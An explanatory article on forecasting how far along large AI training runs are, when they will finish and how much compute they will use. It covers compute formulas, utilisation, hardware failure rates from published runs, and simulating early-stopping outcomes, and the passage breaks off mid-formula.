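# Forecasting the remaining progress and compute use of large AI training runs

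## What is being forecast, and how a training run ends

A training run is one continuous effort to adjust a machine-learning model's parameters on data, from the first update to the last one that the developer keeps. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. The long first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That many chips are expensive, so developers and funders want to know how far along a run is, when it will end and how much computation it will have used by then.

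Training repeats one small operation, called a step, many times. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch, which is a fixed number of training examples, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers of language models count their data in tokens, which are words and word fragments. The total number of tokens is the number per step multiplied by the number of steps, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this relation to calculate its compute. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Small models often make many passes. The plan for the larger of the two models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, was one epoch. That meant 5.93 trillion tokens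 in batches of about 8 million, or more than 700,000 steps.

Loss measures how wrong a model's output is. Training loss is calculated on the batches the model is learning from, and validation loss on data held out from training, so validation loss better indicates how the model will do on new data. For classification models, developers often track validation error instead, which is the share of wrong answers. Testing on held-out data takes time, so the software does it only at intervals, called validation points. The results so far make up the validation curve, which usually falls quickly at first and slowly later, with random noise on top of the trend.

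The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and a learning-rate schedule is the plan for changing it during a run, typically with a short rise followed by a long decline. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a large body of data. Post-training covers the later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software rewards the good ones.

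Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models, it is roughly six operations per parameter per training token. Using that estimate, *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model trained on 9 trillion tokens, at $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion, at $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

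### Four different targets

A forecast can estimate the share of the work done, the time left, the total compute used by the end, or the final loss. People easily switch between these in conversation ("it's nearly there"), which causes mistakes because the four depend on different things.

Take an invented run of 10,000 steps. Each step costs $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, which is about right for a billion parameters and a million tokens per batch, and the machines get through 100 steps an hour. The whole run then needs 100 hours and $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Suppose that the validation loss after $n$ steps is

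$$L(n) = 2 + \frac{8}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The loss falls from 10 after the first step to 2.08 after the last. After one hour, at step 100, it is already 2.8, so the run has made 91% of its loss reduction with 1% of its work done. At hour 25 the loss is 2.16, and the run has made 99% of the reduction with 75 hours left. Anyone judging progress by the loss curve would think the run was over.

Now let something change at hour 25. Another job might take half of the machines, or the developer might decide to double the length.

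| Seen from hour 25 | Share of work done | Time left | Total compute | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run continues as planned | 25% | 75 hours | $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | 2.080 |
| Speed halves | 25% | 150 hours | $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | 2.080 |
| Length doubles to 20,000 steps | 12.5% | 175 hours | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 2.057 |

Losing half of the machines doubles the time left but doesn't change the share done, the compute or the final loss. Doubling the length of the run halves the share done and doubles the compute, but changes the final loss by only about 0.02. A forecaster can therefore predict a run's final loss almost exactly and still be wrong by a factor of two about its compute.

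Real curves are harder to extrapolate than this one. The loss depends on the learning rate as well as the step count, and it often drops when the learning rate starts its final decline. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) records such a drop in the training of a Tamil language model, but the developers switched to a new data mix and longer texts at the same time, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. Changing the model design can also change how much training is needed to reach a given loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a redesigned 7-billion-parameter model reached the same loss on web text as its predecessor with 35% fewer tokens.

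A forecast of total compute also depends on which training stages count as part of the run. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares several small models by training compute, but its figure for its own model includes pretraining and fine-tuning and omits reinforcement learning, while its figure for one rival covers only a single late stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is more careful. It calculates compute separately for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its reinforcement learning figure includes the operations used to generate the model's practice answers. If a compute forecast doesn't name the stages it covers, it can be off by a whole stage's compute even when its estimates for the stages it includes are accurate.

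### Work left, divided by speed

Forecasts of the time left nearly all rest on one identity:

$$\text{time left} = \frac{\text{work left}}{\text{current speed}}.$$

The unit of work can be steps, tokens or FLOP, provided that it is the same above and below the line.

Software engineers used this identity on other slow jobs before anyone applied it to model training. A progress indicator continually estimates the time left and the share of the work done. Luo, Naughton and colleagues worked on one for long database searches in *Toward a Progress Indicator for Database Queries*, and Microsoft added such indicators to SQL Server about ten years after the first proposals. In a 2017 position paper, *Toward a Progress Indicator for Machine Learning Model Building and Data Mining*, Gang Luo argued that model training needed the same thing and that no machine-learning software offered more than a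 trivial version. Some packages showed the number of epochs completed, which is of little use without knowing how many there will be. Another workaround was to predict the total time before the start and subtract the time elapsed, but this is inaccurate when the first prediction is poor or other jobs slow the computer down.

As evidence of demand, Luo cites programmers who asked on the forum Stack Overflow for a progress bar in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and a progress bar that someone had written for Keras, a neural-network library. Luo worried most about people with little training in the field, such as healthcare researchers, who underestimate how long a model takes, conclude that the program has frozen, and give up on it. Experts could also use a progress bar to plan their time and to decide which jobs to hold back on a crowded cluster. *Progress Indication for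 Deep Learning Model Training*, a later set of slides by Luo, adds a commercial case. Yasser Ibrahim, the head of distributed machine learning at Amazon, had a team that took several months to train the speech-recognition network for the Alexa assistant. The team retrained the network periodically and wanted each retraining to finish within a given time, so it had to choose the right number of machines beforehand.

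Luo's 2017 design counts work in a unit called U, most simply one training example processed once. A training set of 50,000 examples processed 20 times is then a job of one million U. The indicator measures how many U the machine has completed per second over a short recent window, such as ten seconds, and divides the remaining U by that speed to estimate the time left. In Luo's example, a job of 361,187 U is 25% done and running at 103 U per second. Dividing the remaining three quarters by 103 gives 2,630 seconds, so the display shows 43 minutes and 50 seconds left. When several machines share the job, the estimate is based on the one expected to finish last.

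When the number of passes is unknown, the design starts with a guess based on earlier jobs. After a few passes, it fits a falling curve $a + bn^{-c}$ to the results (the invented run above has $a = 2$, $b = 8$ and $c = 0.5$) and calculates when the curve will meet the stopping condition. The paper only proposes this design and reports no working indicator or measured error. Its entry on neural networks gives only the amount of computation in one epoch. Three years later, Dong and Luo (2020) presented the first techniques for deep learning in *Progress Indication for Deep Learning Model Training*.

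On a large run, the "current" speed in the identity has to be an average over days that includes idle hours. Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to test a forecast that leaves those hours out. Its pretraining ran for about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) at 1,960 tokens per second each. Without interruptions, that makes about 0.82 trillion tokens, leaving 5.11 trillion of the planned total. At that speed, the rest would take 59 more days, but it took 35. The team doubled the number of GPUs, which alone would have cut the forecast to just under 30 days, and ended the run at 5.5 trillion tokens, which cuts it to 27. The other eight days or so were lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble, either before or after the GPUs were doubled. A speed measured over ten seconds while the machine was running well would not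 have accounted for that lost time.

### Three ways for a run to end

The identity is only as accurate as its figure for the work left, and how certain that figure is depends on what will end the run.

In many runs, including most large pretraining runs, the developer fixes the number of steps or tokens at the start, often by working back from a budget. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) shows the usual procedure, dividing the compute budget by the measured FLOP of one step to get the number of steps. The common cosine learning-rate schedule reinforces this commitment, because it lowers the learning rate along a curve that reaches its minimum at the planned last step. *Agaram 2.5B* instead used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. This lets a developer stop at almost any point in the constant phase and finish with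 a short decay. Agaram's run used 43.5 billion tokens at the constant rate and 6.5 billion during the decay. It had no restarts, took about 149 hours, and cost $4,765 in compute credits against a cap of $5,000. While a run's length stays fixed, the remaining work is the planned total minus the work already done, and the main unknown is speed, including time lost to outages.

Under early stopping, a rule ends the run once the validation result has stopped improving. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the stop is "early" because training would otherwise have continued, and that the rule ends it because more training would no longer help or would make the model overfit. The common version sets how many validation points to wait for an improvement (patience) and how large the improvement must be (min_delta). Runs normally have a maximum length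 too. In *Improving the Accuracy of Progress Indication for Constructing Deep Learning Models* (Dong, Zhang and Luo, 2022), a run that never satisfies the rule ends after a maximum number of epochs that the user has chosen.

Here the number of steps is the main unknown. Speed is easy to measure because, according to Luo's slides, each batch takes about the same time as the one before. Suppose that the invented run has a validation point every 500 steps and stops at the first one where the loss has fallen by less than 0.01 since the last. It ends at step 4,000. With a threshold of 0.005 it ends at step 6,000, and with 0.02 at step 2,500. A little noise in the measured loss can have the same effect as moving the threshold, so at step 2,500 a forecaster could not tell whether the run was finished or less than half done. The share of the work done is therefore also a forecast, because it depends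 on the total number of steps.

Not everyone uses such rules. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), which compares models that predict patient outcomes, turns early stopping off by default to keep the comparison fair. In a side test on one dataset, early stopping slightly improved one neural network on one measure, but predictions were generally worse than with a fixed 300 epochs of training.

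Other runs end when a person decides to stop them. Users interviewed for *IBM Deep Learning Service* (2017) wanted to be told when accuracy had reached a plateau, because they might then want to end the job. Post-training often ends only this way. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. People also overrule the other two kinds of ending. The Olmo 3 team set a cosine schedule of 5.93 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model but stopped at 5.5 trillion, when the learning rate was still slightly above its intended final value. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team stretched the second half of a 5-trillion-token schedule so that the whole schedule covered 5.93 trillion.

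The largest unknown in these cases is when the developer will decide to stop, which chip speed and the shape of the curve don't determine. Budgets, release dates and test results affect the decision, but outsiders rarely see them. How much the decision matters varies a good deal by training stage. Cutting Olmo 3's pretraining short removed 7% of the planned tokens. The final reinforcement-learning runs for the same model took about five days, and after the release the team resumed the best one and trained it for another 21 days.

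## Forecasting compute and finish date when the length is fixed

A developer who fixes the number of training tokens and keeps to it knows the total compute to within about ten percent before training starts. The finish date is less certain because it also depends on how much of the chips' speed the software can use and how much time the run loses to faults. The forecaster counts the operations, divides them by a realistic speed, adds time for interruptions, and repeats the calculation with measured values once training is under way.

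### Counting the work

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two standard ways to count. One starts from the model's architecture. It is the rule of six operations per parameter per token, which holds for large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six is a sum. Running the model on a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. A model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 13 trillion tokens therefore needs

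$$6 \times (120 \times 10^{9}) \times (13 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

For a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ has to be the number of parameters active per token, not the total. Such a model keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count would give $7.2 \times 10^{25}$, about 21 times too much.

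Long texts cause a different error. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, an operation called attention compares each token with the earlier ones in the same text. This work grows with the length of the text and doesn't depend on the parameter count, so $6PD$ leaves it out. Its size is easy to estimate. A model with $l$ layers and width $d$ (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) has about $12ld^2$ parameters, which makes $24ld^2$ operations per token in the forward direction. Attention over a text of $T$ tokens adds about $2lTd$. The ratio is

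$$\frac{2lTd}{24ld^2} = \frac{T}{12d}.$$

For a model with a width of 10,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add 7% to the compute, and texts of 128,000 tokens more than double it. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives a similar test, but it compares a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, because any billion-parameter model would pass the test at any text length in use.

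The ratio can also overstate the compute used for attention, because developers often pack several short documents into one long training sequence and block attention between them. Reflection did this, and attention made up only about 2% of Beam's pretraining compute.

The short formula works well for ordinary dense models. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model from Switzerland, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the developers' estimate is 7% higher, at $6.74 \times 10^{24}$. That difference is well within the 30% margin the Commission accepts.

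### From operations to days

The other way to count starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ the utilisation, which is the share of that peak that training achieves. If the number of chips changes during the run, the forecaster applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

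With $C$ already known from the architecture, the same equation gives the duration. Suppose that the 120-billion-parameter model trains on 4,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation they perform $1.58 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, so

$$L = \frac{9.36 \times 10^{24}}{4{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40} \approx 5.9 \text{ million seconds},$$

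or about 68 days without a single stop. Uptime is the share of calendar time that goes into steps the run keeps. Some developers call it goodput or effective training time. At 90% uptime the run takes 76 days.

On day 30, with uptime at 90% so far, the machines have done 27 days' worth of work out of 68.5, so the run is 39% done. The 41.5 days of work that remain will take 46 calendar days if uptime holds, and 52 if it falls to 80%. Other changes move the date just as easily:

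| Change on day 30 | Days left |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Uptime falls from 90% to 80% | 52 |
| Utilisation falls from 40% to 35% | 53 |
| Another job takes 1,000 of the chips | 61 |
| The developer adds 4,000 chips, with utilisation and uptime unchanged | 23 |

The planned training still needs $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in every row, but the machines perform slightly more than that because the run has to repeat some steps after a crash. The hardware formula includes those repeated steps if $L$ covers all the time the chips were computing, while the architecture formula always leaves them out.

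### Choosing a utilisation figure

Published utilisation varies so much that using another run's figure is risky. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% with texts of 131,072 tokens. Beam reached 21% when running steadily.

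A run with low utilisation can still be fast. Beam's developers measured utilisation against the peak of a newer chip, 2,250 trillion operations per second, which is more than twice that of the H100. Their 21% is about 470 trillion useful operations per second per chip, more than the 430 trillion Meta got at 43% on the H100. A forecaster who applies the old percentage to a new generation of chips will therefore predict too early a finish date.

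The percentage also depends on what the developer counts as useful work. Reflection left attention out of its count. In a later training stage, utilisation was 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000, but some of that drop occurs because attention makes up a larger share of the work when texts are longer. Developers also normally leave out recomputation, in which the chips calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, so it takes time but adds nothing to $C$. The safest approach is to measure tokens per second on the machines used for the run and convert that to utilisation with the same formula that produced $C$. Any omissions then cancel out, as long as the text length stays the same.

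Small tests are a poor guide to training speed on the full cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations study by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a Korean language model with 102 billion parameters. When the team went from 16 machines to 60, speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, apparently per GPU, and the team needed several rounds of tuning to recover it. Storage also became a bottleneck at 60 machines, though it had not been one in tests on two to four. At one point the data-loading software took over eight hours to start.

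The Commission's worked examples use a guess for utilisation. In one, a model trained with 370,000 hours of H100 time at an assumed 50% utilisation uses $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At 40%, which is closer to what Meta measured on the same type of chip, the total would be $5.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

### How often large runs stop

Large runs stop often because the GPUs have to combine their results after every batch, so one broken GPU can halt thousands. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. Hardware was the confirmed or suspected cause of 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and GPU faults alone caused 268 of them, or 64%. The report's figure of 58.7% for GPU faults doesn't match its own counts. Software handled nearly all the restarts, people had to step in for significant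 repairs only three times, and effective training time stayed above 90%.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, followed two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, a dense model over three months and a mixture-of-experts model over one. They report effective training time of up to 97%, with the mixture-of-experts run lower than the dense one. An older record comes from Meta's OPT-175B, which had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Dividing by the number of GPUs and days makes these runs roughly comparable:

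| Run or cluster | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 weeks | over 40 | 2.9 | not given |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 0.47 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense | 9,600 | 3 months | 155 | 0.18 | up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts | 9,600 | 1 month | 94 | 0.33 | below the dense run |
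| Solar Open cluster | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 0.61 | not given |
| Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 0.77 | 77% |

The rows cover slightly different events. Beam's figure counts recoveries, the ByteDance figures count failures that the system resolved (excluding planned code changes), and the Solar Open figure counts recorded faults. The Solar Open cluster also started 224 multi-machine sessions in 73 days, far more than its fault count would suggest, though some may not have been restarts. Even so, the figures for the recent runs are within a factor of about four of each other, which is close enough for a first forecast.

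*MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting pretraining time, converts such rates into days. It starts with the effective training time and adds the time spent on the first start-up, recovering from failures, and saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and its training state from which a run can resume. *MoFa* calculates the number of failures by multiplying the number of machines, the failures per machine per day, and the number of days.

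At Meta's rate, the 4,000-chip run would have 1.9 interruptions a day, or about 130 over 68 days of training. If each one stops training for an hour, the run takes 74 days. Beam's rate gives 210 interruptions and 77 days. Both estimates are close to 90% uptime, so that is a fair assumption for a cluster that is working well. At the OPT rate, the same run would take 101 days.

This is also why doubling the chips on day 30 would leave more than 23 days of the run. Twice as many chips fail twice as often, but the training time halves, so the hours lost to failures stay about the same. If utilisation also falls by as much as Meta's did when it doubled its GPUs, the remaining time is nearer 27 days.

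At still larger sizes, a run that needed an hour to recover from each interruption would hardly advance. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate that Lablup cites. *MCCL* (2026) cites another estimate, based only on network links with a five-year average life, that puts the first failure within half an hour.

Operators can lose much less time to each stop. ByteDance keeps spare machines started and checked, so they can replace faulty ones immediately. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, its system resumed after a code change in 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds when rescheduling the whole job. It also saved a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1%, whereas many systems save only every half hour or every 100 steps.

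### Forecasts against outcomes

A simple forecast based on the figures Beam's developers published would have underestimated how long pretraining took. At the steady 21% utilisation, 6,144 chips would have finished $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 13.3 days, but pretraining took 21.9 days.

The run kept no steps from about five of the extra days, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. The 103 stops would account for only 17 hours if each had lasted 9.7 minutes, the median time from a failure to the next step. Most of the remaining 2.6 days presumably went to longer outages and to repeating steps lost since the last checkpoint.

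The run was also slow after each restart. It typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%, and on 19 occasions it crashed again before it recovered. These slow periods lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, which added about two more days. That leaves well over a day that the published figures don't account for.

With the same figures, the hardware formula can greatly overestimate compute. Using 18% utilisation and counting only the 77% of time that produced steps that were kept, it gives $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 8% or 9% above the architecture count. Using 21% utilisation and the full 21.9 days, it gives $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, an overestimate of 64%.

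Apertus lost time on a similar scale. Its main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding downtime, loading and early performance problems. On 4,096 GPUs that is 61 days, but the developers think 90 days is realistic once overheads are included. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the supercomputer's side of the same run, which lasted roughly three months. Problems with drivers, the network and shared storage made speed vary a lot in the early production runs. Moving the training data to faster storage helped steady it. The operators also lent the project extra machines so it could meet its release deadlines.

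Olmo 3 lost about eight days to crashes and restarts during its main pretraining stage, which left uptime at about 80%. A cost forecast, unlike a compute forecast, has to include idle chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole project at $2.75 million by charging for all 1,024 GPUs over the 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation.

On shared clusters, waiting for machines can delay a training run as much as hardware failures do. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective pretraining times of 36 and 49 days for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and a forecast of about 215 days for a 40-billion-parameter model still in training. The actual elapsed time was longer because hardware failed, the new cluster needed maintenance, and, once the cluster had opened to other users, every restarted job had to queue until enough machines were free.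 *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a successor to Apertus, was also developed on a supercomputer shared with other projects, and its reservation grew from about 150 machines to 600 during the work. A forecast for such a run needs a schedule of how many machines will be available, as well as a failure rate.

Small runs are much easier to forecast. *Agaram 2.5B* used a single rented machine with eight GPUs. Because a file was missing, the team skipped its planned speed test and launched with default settings. The team set the machine's deadline at 155.5 hours of training, and training took 147.7 hours.

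Speed can improve during a run too. ByteDance launched both of its production runs with a basic version of the training code and improved it during the runs. By the end, utilisation was 1.25 times its starting value for the dense model and 1.58 times for the mixture-of-experts model. A forecast based on the first week's speed would have overestimated the training time.

In the three large runs with enough data for a comparison (Beam, Apertus and Olmo 3), downtime and slow running added between 25% and 64% to the ideal time. For both Beam and Apertus, the two counts of compute differed by less than 10%. When the token budget is fixed, a forecaster should therefore put much more effort into measuring uptime than into refining $6PD$. Adding or removing chips can change the finish date even more, but operators usually know about these changes beforehand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks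 AI trends, thinks developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort.

### Reading the log and updating the forecast

A useful training log has a line for every step with the time, the step number, the tokens processed so far, the loss, the speed, and the number of chips in use. Most of the causes of delay leave a recognisable pattern:

| Cause | Pattern in the log | Change to the forecast |
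|---|---|---|
| Crash and restart | A gap in the times, then step numbers that jump back and repeat | Lower uptime |
| Silent hang | No new lines and no error until a timeout | Lower uptime |
| Slow return to speed | Low speed for up to an hour after a restart | Lower average utilisation |
| Slow machine or congested network | A drop in speed with no error | Lower speed until someone fixes it |
| Chips added or removed | A jump in total speed, with speed per chip almost unchanged | New chip count from that date |
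| Better training code | A restart, then higher speed per chip | Higher utilisation from that date |
| Larger batch | Longer steps, with tokens per second almost unchanged | None, if the count is in tokens |

Suppose the 4,000-chip run uses batches of 16 million tokens, so a step takes 7.3 seconds. It crashes at step 350,400 and resumes ten minutes later from its last checkpoint, at step 350,000. It then needs another 49 minutes to get back to where it was, so the crash delays the run by about an hour, although the gap in the log is only ten minutes. A progress display that adds up every token the machines have processed will count those 400 steps twice. The correct measure of progress is the number of tokens up to the latest step that the run has kept.

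Tokens are also a better unit of progress than steps. Meta started Llama 3 with 4 million tokens per batch, doubled that early on, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion tokens. Steps after the second change each did twice as much work as those just before it. Early in the run, a forecast based on the share of steps completed would therefore have underestimated the remaining work.

A run can be well behind schedule even if its log shows no crashes, because hangs and slow machines are harder to spot. *Mycroft* (2025) distinguishes failures that halt training without an obvious alert from those that only slow it down. Wan and colleagues note that a hung job may write nothing until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes, and that one such case took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. A slow machine may never report an error. On the Solar Open cluster, which didn't record speed at every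 step, operators noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Lablup cites a study of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs in which 59% of the jobs had slow components and finished 35% late on average.

Other variation in speed is harmless. Meta saw it change by 1% or 2% over the day because the midday heat made the GPUs run slightly slower, so a forecast based on one hour's speed would change with the temperature.

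To update the forecast, it helps to measure running speed and uptime separately. Running speed needs only a day or so of recent data, but should start again after a change in chips, code or text length. Uptime needs a longer period because interruptions are irregular. With uptime included, the earlier formula for the time left becomes

$$\text{days left} = \frac{\text{tokens left}}{\text{tokens per day while running} \times \text{uptime}}.$$

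The training run in the 4,000-chip example processes 190 billion tokens in a full day without downtime. On day 30 it has 7.9 trillion tokens left, which gives the same 46 days at 90% uptime.

A forecast should include planned maintenance by date and adjust the uptime figure for known repairs. For example, Reflection relaunched the Beam run with a set of fixes for the last 20% of steps, and effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That last part took 3.4 days, compared with the 4.6 days it would have taken at the average pace until then.

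The amount of history needed to estimate uptime depends on the size of the run. With two or three interruptions a day, two weeks of data contain 30 or 40, enough for a usable average. The smaller *LLM360 K2* (2025) run, on 480 GPUs, had hardware trouble almost every week. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between hardware failures and one unbroken session of 12 days. A forecaster who measured uptime during those 12 days would have found no downtime. For runs like these, failure rates from earlier jobs on the same cluster are a better starting point than a short period without failures.

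## Forecasting when early stopping will end a run

If a stopping rule will end the run, nobody knows beforehand how many tokens or steps are left. The forecaster has to predict when the validation results will satisfy the rule before using the formula for the days left. Dong and Luo's method, published in 2020, fits a trend to the results so far, simulates 2,000 noisy continuations of the curve, and applies the stopping rule to each. The fullest account is in Dong's doctoral dissertation, *Deep Learning Classification of Spinal Osteoporotic Compression Fractures on Radiographs* (2024).

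### Counting the work

The method counts work in U, the unit from Luo's 2017 design, with one U for each training example processed once. Testing the model on an example only runs it forwards, which takes about a third of the operations needed for training, so it costs a third of a U. The whole run costs

$$\text{cost} = n_b B + n_v \frac{V}{3},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of batches, $B$ the number of examples per batch, $n_v$ the number of validation points and $V$ the number of examples in the validation set. If a validation point follows every $g$ batches and the rule ends the run, then $n_b = g\,n_v$. The user chooses $B$, $g$ and $V$ before training, so $n_v$ is the only unknown.

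The user's maximum number of epochs limits the run to $v_{\max}$ validation points. Until the third validation result arrives, the method forecasts that the run will reach this maximum.

In one of Dong's tests, the training set had 50,000 images and the validation set had 10,000. Each batch held 128 images, and validation ran every 390 batches, or about once per epoch. Training between validation points took 49,920 U, and each validation took 3,333 U. With a maximum of 150 epochs, the first forecast was therefore about 8.0 million U. If early stopping ends such a run at validation point 60, the run uses only 3.2 million U, and the first forecast is 2.5 times the actual total.

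Multiplying the number of U by the operations needed to train on one example converts the forecast to FLOP.

### The exact stopping rule

Many versions of early stopping exist, and Dong and colleagues give a precise definition of the one that the method assumes. Let $e_j$ be the validation error at point $j$, $p$ the patience and $\delta$ the min_delta. Training ends at the first point $k$ for which

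$$e_{k-p} - e_i < \delta \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } k-p+1 \text{ to } k.$$

At each validation point, the software compares the last $p$ results with the one just before them. It ends the run if none of the $p$ results is lower than that earlier one by at least $\delta$. With a patience of $p = 10$, the earliest possible stop is at point 11.

A more familiar version compares each new result with the best one so far. When min_delta is zero, both versions end a run at the same point unless two results tie.

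The choice of stopping rule can change the length of a run considerably. *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* (2021) describes the usual rules as heuristics that don't determine whether a network has stopped learning, and proposes a statistical test on the accuracy curve instead. Compared with all but two of the popular rules, the test stopped training in 77% or less of the steps, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The other two rules stopped even sooner than the test but reduced final accuracy by 2% to 4%.

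A forecaster can use a different stopping rule in Dong and Luo's simulation if the rule depends only on the validation curve. Dong mentions a rule based on statistics of the gradients, which are the calculated directions for changing the parameters. The forecaster couldn't apply that rule to a simulated validation curve, because the curve contains no gradients.

### Why the smooth trend gives the wrong answer

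The method treats the validation curve as a smooth trend plus random noise with an average of zero. The trend is an inverse power curve,

$$r(j) = a\,j^{-b} + c,$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all positive. It levels off towards $c$. The software chooses the three values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the results. It uses at most the last 50 results, because older ones may say little about where the curve is going.

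Extending this curve to find where it satisfies the stopping rule, as Luo's 2017 design did, rarely works. If min_delta is zero, for example, the rule requires the error to rise at some point, but the fitted curve never rises. The forecast would then always be the run's maximum length, however often such runs stop early in practice.

A positive min_delta doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the true trend is

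$$r(j) = 0.5\,j^{-0.5} + 0.1,$$

with a patience of 10 and a min_delta of 0.001. Since the curve always falls, the rule is satisfied once the total fall over ten points is below 0.001. From point 179 to point 189 the curve falls by 0.001002, and from point 180 to point 190 by 0.000994. The smooth curve therefore stops at point 190.

Now suppose the measured errors include noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The trend at point 50 is 0.1707, so a result two standard deviations low would be 0.1507. The run would then continue past point 60 only if one of the next ten results were 0.1497 or lower. That would take another unusually low result, because the trend falls only to 0.1645 by point 60. There is about a 65% chance that none of the ten is low enough, in which case the rule ends the run at point 60 or has already ended it.

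The outcome depends heavily on that one measurement:

| Measured error at point 50 | Chance that point 50 triggers a stop at point 60 |
|---|---|
| On the trend | 0.01% |
| One standard deviation low | 7% |
| Two standard deviations low | 65% |
| Three standard deviations low | 97% |

Only about one result in 44 is two or more standard deviations below the trend, but one can occur at any validation point. Averaged over all possible noise values, the result at point 50 has about a 6% chance of triggering a stop ten points later. The chance is about 9% for point 100, because the trend is flatter by then and takes longer to fall below a lucky result. Few noisy runs would get near point 190.

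Noise can also make a run longer. If the trend were flat, a run that followed the smooth curve exactly would stop at point 11, the first opportunity. With noise of the same size as before, each point has only about one chance in ten of triggering a stop, because at least one of the next ten results will usually be lower. So a forecaster can't correct an estimate based on the smooth curve by always subtracting a fixed amount.

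*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) points out that the learning curves of deep networks are so noisy that it is hard to tell real progress from a passing fluctuation. This makes stopping rules hard to design and early stopping hard to forecast. The review adds that validation results can mislead when the held-out data are scarce or unrepresentative. For a forecast, though, it doesn't matter whether a low result reflects a better model or luck, because the software will apply the rule either way.

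### Simulating the rest of the run

Monte Carlo simulation estimates an uncertain outcome by generating many random versions of it. Dong and Luo use it to imitate the noise that the smooth curve leaves out. After fitting the trend, the software estimates the variance of the noise as the average squared difference between the results and the fitted curve:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=n-w+1}^{n} \left[e_j - r(j)\right]^2,$$

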